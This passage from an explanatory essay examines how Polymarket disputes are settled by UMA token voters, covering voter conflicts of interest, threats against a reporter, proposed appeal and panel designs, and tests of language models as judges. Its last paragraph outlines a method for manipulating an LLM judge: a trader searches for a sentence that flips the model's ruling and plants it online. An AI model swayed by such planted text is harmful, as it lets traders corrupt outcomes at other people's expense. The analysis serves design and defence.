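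Those two votes probably mattered less than two public statements. On 29 March the implied chance of Yes began a climb that reached 96.5%, apparently because a voter with about a tenth of the votes announced on Discord that he would vote Yes. Encrypting votes does little good if large holders announce theirs. Polymarket then published a note saying that credible reporting had not reached a consensus that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the contract settled as No.

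Polymarket calls such notes clarifications and tells voters to take them into account. The notes can steer voters away from a false answer, but they also give Polymarket much of the power it says it has left to UMA. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that a trader made this complaint in June 2026, after Polymarket added a note to a contract on Bitcoin sales by the company Strategy. The trader argued that voters had to approve the note's reading even if they thought it ridiculous.

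### How often voters have a stake

Devor checked a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period. In 36 of them (72%), at least one UMA voter had an active bet on the contract, and these voters always voted for the side they had bet on. The Journal looked at a full year and found such a voter in more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five. The gap is too large to be chance, so either the two counted differently or conflicts of interest had become much more common.

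Neither analysis shows that these voters changed a result, and Devor quotes Lambur as saying they didn't. A voter may also have bet on an answer because she believed it, and then voted for it honestly.

In an interview with the Journal, a voter known as Scout acknowledged routinely betting on disputes while voting on them. He argued that voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on research. Scout sat on a committee that casts pooled votes for other token holders, and the pool accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes. The pool fired him in April 2026 over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied.

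### Pressure on a reporter

A trader can also try to influence the reporting that voters rely on. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. According to Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), traders had wagered more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about Iranian strikes, under which intercepted missiles didn't count. Traders whose bets depended on an interception wanted Fabian to change his report.

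They began with polite emails. Somebody then circulated a fake screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree to a correction. Another trader offered a journalist a share of his winnings for getting Fabian to change the story. Finally, a man who said he stood to lose $900,000 threatened Fabian's life and promised to spend at least that much to "finish" him, but Fabian didn't change the report.

The sum is why a reporter is an attractive target. Buying enough UMA tokens to control a vote would cost millions of dollars, and token holders can lose money if their ruling destroys trust. Fabian had no financial interest in the contract and had never agreed to settle it, so nobody was paying him to withstand the pressure.

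### Can better rules protect the ruling?

UMA could reject votes from wallets that hold contracts on the outcome, but a trader could vote from another wallet or pay somebody who holds no contracts to vote. A ban might also exclude many voters, since the Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. If it did, attackers would need fewer tokens to control the vote. A larger penalty for voting against the majority would make failed attacks more expensive, but it would also push honest voters to vote the way they expect the majority to.

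Relying on several sources helps if their errors are independent. If each of three sources has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and a trader who wants a false answer has to corrupt two of them. If all three repeat one reporter's story, the trader only has to corrupt that reporter.

Another option is to let a small random panel decide and draw a larger one on appeal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how decentralized prediction markets work, supports this design because it makes capturing the panel more expensive only when a dispute continues. Suppose attackers own 30% of the tokens and the chance of being picked is proportional to tokens held. They would hold a majority on 22% of three-person panels but only 5% of fifteen-person panels. If they owned more than half of the tokens, a larger panel would make their majority more likely.

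Liu and colleagues propose an appeal to a trusted reviewer. After a vote, the winning side's tokens would stay locked for a time, and anyone could post a bond to demand a review. The reviewer could confiscate the tokens behind a false ruling and use them to compensate traders, although the contract's payout would stand. In the earlier example, attackers who used 13 million tokens to make $5 million would lose all of those tokens, worth $6.5 million, even if the token's price held up.

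The proposal also pays voters for checking the facts. In simulations, paying them at most about $480 per contract attracted enough voters in 99% of the cases that UMA's stake was large enough to secure, even when checking cost each voter $4 on average. However, the security proof assumes that somebody appeals every false ruling, that the reviewer is always right and that each question has one correct answer. The proposal therefore offers little help with the dispute over Zelensky's suit, and it adds a reviewer whom traders could bribe.

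Polymarket hasn't adopted this plan. Its new system can take outcomes from UMA, Chainlink and other services, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), but this doesn't by itself add a way to appeal an outcome.

### Settling on a later forecast

A market might not need anyone to decide the outcome. In 2023 Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed a "self-resolving" market, in which people give forecasts one after another and can see all the earlier ones. The market has a fixed probability of ending after each forecast. When it ends, it pays most forecasters according to how well they predicted the last forecast, rather than the actual outcome.

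The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and has her own information, so her forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. If Ann expects later forecasters to be honest, her best prediction of the last forecast is her own honest estimate. The three researchers prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under their assumptions about what people know.

UMA's voters also get paid for agreeing with one another, but they vote at the same time, so none of them can learn from the rest. The self-resolving market shares UMA's main weakness. If all forecasters expect the others to forecast 90% regardless of the facts, each does best by forecasting 90% too. The random ending makes it harder to bribe the last forecaster, because nobody knows in advance who that will be. But a coalition that supplied most of the forecasts could still steer the result, and members who also held ordinary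 contracts on that result would have a strong reason to try.

### Language models as judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace UMA's voters. They gave five models web search and the rules of 259 disputed contracts, and told them to use only information from before the vote ended. They asked each model three times and took its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 88%. GPT-4o agreed in 78.4%, and a version of it built for search in 71.4%.

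These figures measure agreement with UMA, so a model that repeated one of UMA's mistakes would be marked correct. The test may also have been too easy. Some models could have learned the results in training, and a web search might have turned up the contract's price during the vote, which often reveals how the vote is going.

Using several copies of one model would add little protection. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 249 of the 259 cases, but its majority answer differed from UMA's in 28. Only 10 cases were split, so at least 18 of those 28 answers were unanimous. If UMA was right in those cases, all three copies on a panel would have been wrong. The 2.8% error rate for three independent sources doesn't apply to judges that make the same mistakes.

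A panel of different models would be safer, though models that search the same web pages can still be misled by the same false report. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) favors using language models for routine questions and leaving ambiguous ones to people. That division would save work, but UMA's voters are hardest to check on ambiguous questions.

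A model acting as judge doesn't hold contracts and can't accept a bribe. But a trader with access to the same model can question it in private as often as she likes, until she finds a sentence that changes its ruling. She then only has to get that sentence published somewhere the judge will look. She couldn't test sentences in advance like this on UMA's voters or on Fabian.
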